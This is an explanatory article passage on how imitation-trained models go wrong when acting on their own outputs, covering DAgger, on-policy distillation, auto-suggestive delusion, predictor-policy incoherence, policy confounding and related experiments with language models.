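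After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the models provably satisfies a bound of the second kind, plus a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best single model across all the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if no available model can copy the expert in those situations. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Unlike ordinary imitation, which needs only recordings of the expert, it needs the expert to be available throughout training.

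### Training language models on their own text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. Developers often train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. If the student learns only from texts the teacher wrote, it is not trained to continue its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic bound to this case, with the number of tokens in place of the number of steps.

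In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher rates each token given what the student has written so far. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, credits DAgger as an inspiration and gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student did arithmetic instead. The teacher gave low ratings to the phrases that led the student astray, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

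The report cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Training | AIME'24 score | GPU hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's texts only | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning added | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines obtained a similar result. A student trained on the teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts reached 60%, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The company estimates, by extrapolating a trend, that reaching 70% with the teacher's answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts.

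Compounding error may not explain all of these large savings. The teacher that rated the student's text was a different model from the one that wrote the original answers, and its ratings contain more information per token than a finished text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the correct answer, also uses the student's own text, so the advantage over reinforcement learning must come from something else, probably the more detailed feedback.

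The teacher must also be able to recover from the student's mistakes, as *u* in the second bound suggests. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when the student has started wrongly. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) addresses this by first training the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's partial text. On five mathematics benchmarks, with three teacher-student pairs, this made the students more accurate on average than standard on-policy distillation did.

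DAgger is harder to use with agents that take many actions, such as editing files and running programs. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* points out that the expert in DAgger supplies one corrective action at a time. The expert therefore never completes the task, and the developer cannot check its work by, say, running tests on a finished program. Consulting the expert at every step also requires a lot of computation.

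### Actions mistaken for evidence

A model's inputs often include traces of earlier actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a model that is trained to copy drivers and whose inputs include the brake light on the dashboard. The light usually comes on shortly before the driver brakes further, so the model may learn to brake whenever the light is on. In the recordings, a hazard on the road caused both the light and the further braking. When the model drives, the light may be on only because the model has just braked.

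In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study a more general problem that they call auto-suggestive delusion. It can occur when the expert acted on information that the model cannot see. During training, the expert's action is good evidence of that information. When the model chooses the action, the action is no longer evidence of it, but a model that treats its own action like an expert's will draw the same conclusion about what it cannot see.

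Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate this with a stock trader. The trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys in the first case and sells in the second, and always makes a profit. The model sees only the trades and the profits. If rises and falls are equally common, it learns to buy half the time and sell half the time. It also learns that every trade is profitable:

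P(profit | buy) = P(rise | buy) · 1 + P(fall | buy) · 0 = 1

This is correct for the expert's trades, because the expert buys only before a rise. When the model buys, its choice has no connection with what the stock is about to do, so the correct calculation uses the overall frequency of rises:

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) · 1 + P(fall) · 0 = 1/2

The first line conditions on the action, and the second treats it as an intervention. The model will predict a profit on every trade but lose money on half of them. This is the same kind of error as in the hospital example, where severity was unrecorded but the doctors' choices revealed which patients were severely ill.

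Over several decisions, the delusion can also stop a model from learning from its results. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the model's action and *o* what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The extra factor P(*a* | θ) counts the action as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show the effect with a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has to copy this expert without being told which lever is best.

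Suppose the model first pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. With conditioning, the pull raises the probability that lever 3 is best from 20% to 60%, and the loss lowers it only to 33%, which is still twice the probability for any other lever. With intervening, the pull doesn't change the probability, and the loss lowers it from 20% to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong lever in two runs, and in one of them it pulled the same lever 19 times although it won only five times. With intervening, it settled on the best lever in all three runs.

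Language models can have the same problem, because people write with knowledge that is missing from the text. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In most human writing, a sentence naming Maxwell as the author is decent evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, so the model may go on to treat its guess as fact.

A student that copied the expert perfectly in every situation would not suffer from compounding error, but the delusion remains however accurate the model is and however much data it has. Asking the expert to label the model's own attempts can fix both problems if the expert can see the hidden fact. In Ortega and colleagues' version, called counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own, and training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. Since the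 model's own action reveals nothing about what the expert will do next, the model learns not to treat that action as evidence.

This method needs more than recordings. Once the model acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. The developer cannot switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because the hidden fact may have been different in that one. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

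### Playing safe because other players would fail

Douglas and colleagues identify another fault, predictor-policy incoherence, which occurs even if nothing is hidden. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who chooses a heart first wins half the time, whatever they choose later. Any other sequence loses.

A model learns to predict the moves of players who choose at random. Of every eight such players, four open with a diamond, and one of those four plays two more diamonds and wins. The other four open with a heart, and on average two of them win. Two-thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. To make the model play well, a developer has it predict a winning player's moves, so it opens with a heart two-thirds of the time.

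That prediction is correct for the players in the data, but the model does poorly by acting on it. If the model opened with a diamond, it would win every time, because every winner who opened that way played two more diamonds, and the model would copy them. It avoids this better opening because most players who chose it made mistakes later. Ordinary risk models have a similar fault, because they average over what doctors usually do next.

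The problem depends on how well the people in the data follow through. If half of the players who opened with a diamond had completed the sequence, instead of a quarter, winners would have opened with each card equally often. If all of them had completed it, two-thirds of the winners would have opened with a diamond. The problem cannot arise for a decision that has no further choices after it.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

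Both faults come from learning about other agents' actions, so Douglas and colleagues propose letting the model act and retraining it on the results. When a model advises doctors, retraining can go wrong because the predictions change the doctors' decisions. Here the model makes the decisions itself, so the new data show the results of its own policy.

Retraining the model on the outcomes of its own purchases corrects the delusion. The trader knows whether the stock will rise and acts on it, but the model lacks that information, so its purchases are independent of whether the stock will rise. Half of them lose money, and a model retrained on them correctly predicts that half will make a profit. This requires no expert, but the hidden fact must vary independently of the model's action, and the model must see the real outcome. Retraining does not give the model the trader's knowledge, so half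 of its purchases will still lose money.

For incoherence, each round of retraining keeps only the successful attempts and fits a new model to them. With a single decision, the probability of choosing action *a* after *k* rounds is

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(success | a)ᵏ

so the actions most likely to succeed gradually crowd out the rest. With several decisions, the last ones improve first, and the earlier ones improve once the model can be relied on to follow through. In the card game, this gives the following results:

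| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 38% |
| First model, asked for a winner's moves | 33% | 67% |
| Retrained once | 50% | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 67% | 83% |
| Retrained three times | 80% | 90% |
| Retrained four times | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one under several assumptions. The task must have finite numbers of states, actions and steps, and it must end in either success or failure. The model must receive the full state as input, and each new model must fit its data exactly. The original policy must give every action some chance of being chosen in every state, which is a form of positivity.

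Convergence can also be slow. If two actions succeed 51% and 50% of the time and start out equally common, the better one takes about 230 rounds to make up 99% of the actions.

Douglas and colleagues tested the delusion in small experiments with a 15-switch padlock. The correct positions of ten switches were the same in every game, and those of the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew the full code, so the lock always opened once they had flipped the last wrong switch. The model could only guess the five random positions, but it predicted success after its guesses as if an expert had made them.

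Retraining the model on its own games made it much better at predicting its failures, but it still failed almost as often. The gap between its predictions and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 is perfect agreement, while the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Learning from experts was still worthwhile, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks.

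One test of incoherence used a model trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe to generate the moves of a player who wins. Against an opponent who moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win, the model scored 0.71 when it went first. Retraining it on its own games raised this to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when it went second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had gone first in all the retraining games.

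The model clearly played better, but it still fell short of a perfect player, which would almost always beat a random opponent. Its measured incoherence did not fall steadily: when the model went first, incoherence was 4.5 before retraining, 4.0 after one round and 4.6 after two. This does not contradict the paper's theorem, which predicts a decline only in the limit. But the experiment does not show that the better scores came from less incoherence.

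### Habits that fail off the usual path

Training an agent on its own actions can create a new problem, because the agent repeats the same few sequences of actions as its policy improves, and the training data contain less and less of everything else. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies the effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

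In the main example, an agent at the start of a maze sees a green or purple signal and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. After some practice, the agent always takes an upper path when the signal is green and a lower path when it is purple. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can ignore its memory of the signal without losing any reward.

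The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that relied on location went to the wrong goal. The researchers call this policy confounding because the agent's own policy created the correlation between its location and the signal. Under its usual policy, an agent that arrives at the green goal always gets a reward of +1. If something else puts it there, the reward can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

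The habit formed in agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent attempts. Their scores on the icy maze rose, then fell as the agents settled on fixed paths. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, kept doing well on the ice. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, those agents' scores on the ice fell too. DAgger also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, which may give it some protection.

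Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions in the maze with random ones also kept it from losing its ability to cope with the ice. This was not enough in a second task, in which an agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The agent learned to walk to the door whenever it was far along the corridor, because it normally had the key by then. Random actions are also unacceptable in many real tasks, such as driving.

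Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a standard quantity in reinforcement learning can weaken these habits. An algorithm could adjust the policy in proportion to *Q*, the total reward expected after an action. Many algorithms instead use the advantage, *Q* − *V*, where *V* is the average reward expected given what the agent's policy takes into account. Suau proves that

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − average Q of the alternatives)

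Here *p* is the share of cases with this exact state and action, among all cases that look the same to the policy. Common cases therefore have less influence on each update and rare cases have more.

Suppose the policy responds only to location, and the agent is next to the door. Moving towards the door has a *Q* of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent chooses the best action half the time, it has the key in 83% of its visits to this spot. The advantage is 0.31 with the key and −0.70 without it, so the rarer visits without the key have a strong effect. If the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, it almost always has the key, and the advantage with the key falls to 0.006, so further successful trips do little to strengthen the habit. The agent must still have learned from visits without the key earlier, because using the advantage doesn't produce such visits.

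Agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three tasks from the earlier study, while agents trained on *Q* did poorly. PPO failed in that study even though it normally uses advantages. Suau points to the common practice of rescaling the advantages within each batch of data, which removes the effect, and found that agents trained with rescaling again did badly in the altered tasks. However, the researchers designed these small grid worlds to reveal the problem. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks, and training on advantages does not guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes of reward.

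### What researchers have seen in large language models

Ortega, Douglas, Suau and their colleagues demonstrated these faults in simple games. The closest evidence from large language models is about how they respond to their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

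If a model got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected itself, it would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it would have the same chance of completing 693. In tests, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. The error rate rose as the task went on.

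To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. By turn 100, accuracy had fallen even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more mistakes. The earlier mistakes also affected larger models, but not models that reasoned before answering.

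Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. This resembles auto-suggestive delusion if the model treats the errors as evidence of a careless writer. But the model had all the information it needed to add correctly, so the experiment does not test the case where an expert had information the model lacked. The reasoning models' better results could come from working through each sum again or from reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

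*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found behaviour like that of the model with the five levers. A small language model, Gemma2 2B, tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in its input, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly avoided this but explored too little, staying with the best action it had tried so far. The paper suggests that the preference for frequent actions comes from supervised pretraining, and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy.

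Models also differ in how well they recover from a bad start. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted misleading reasoning into the work of 15 openly available language models and tested whether they could return to their original, correct line of thought. It concludes that optimizing a model for benchmarks does not ensure that it can do this. Benchmarks normally let a model work from its own reasoning, so they may seldom test whether it can recover from mistakes it would not have made itself.

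Douglas and colleagues expect reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to reduce both delusion and incoherence. This is plausible because the training uses the model's own outputs, but they did not test it on a language model. The ratings also have to be accurate. If raters cannot tell that Maxwell did not write the paper, they may reward a confident guess, and the model will not get the feedback that the stock-trading model gets from its losses.

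Delusion should be negligible when the model can see everything the expert used. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction, because the action adds no information about anything hidden. Even when something is hidden, Ortega and colleagues expect little difference if later observations soon reveal it. A language model that has the research paper in its input can read the author's name, so an earlier guess matters much less. The risk is greatest when the model must answer from the question alone and cannot look anything up.
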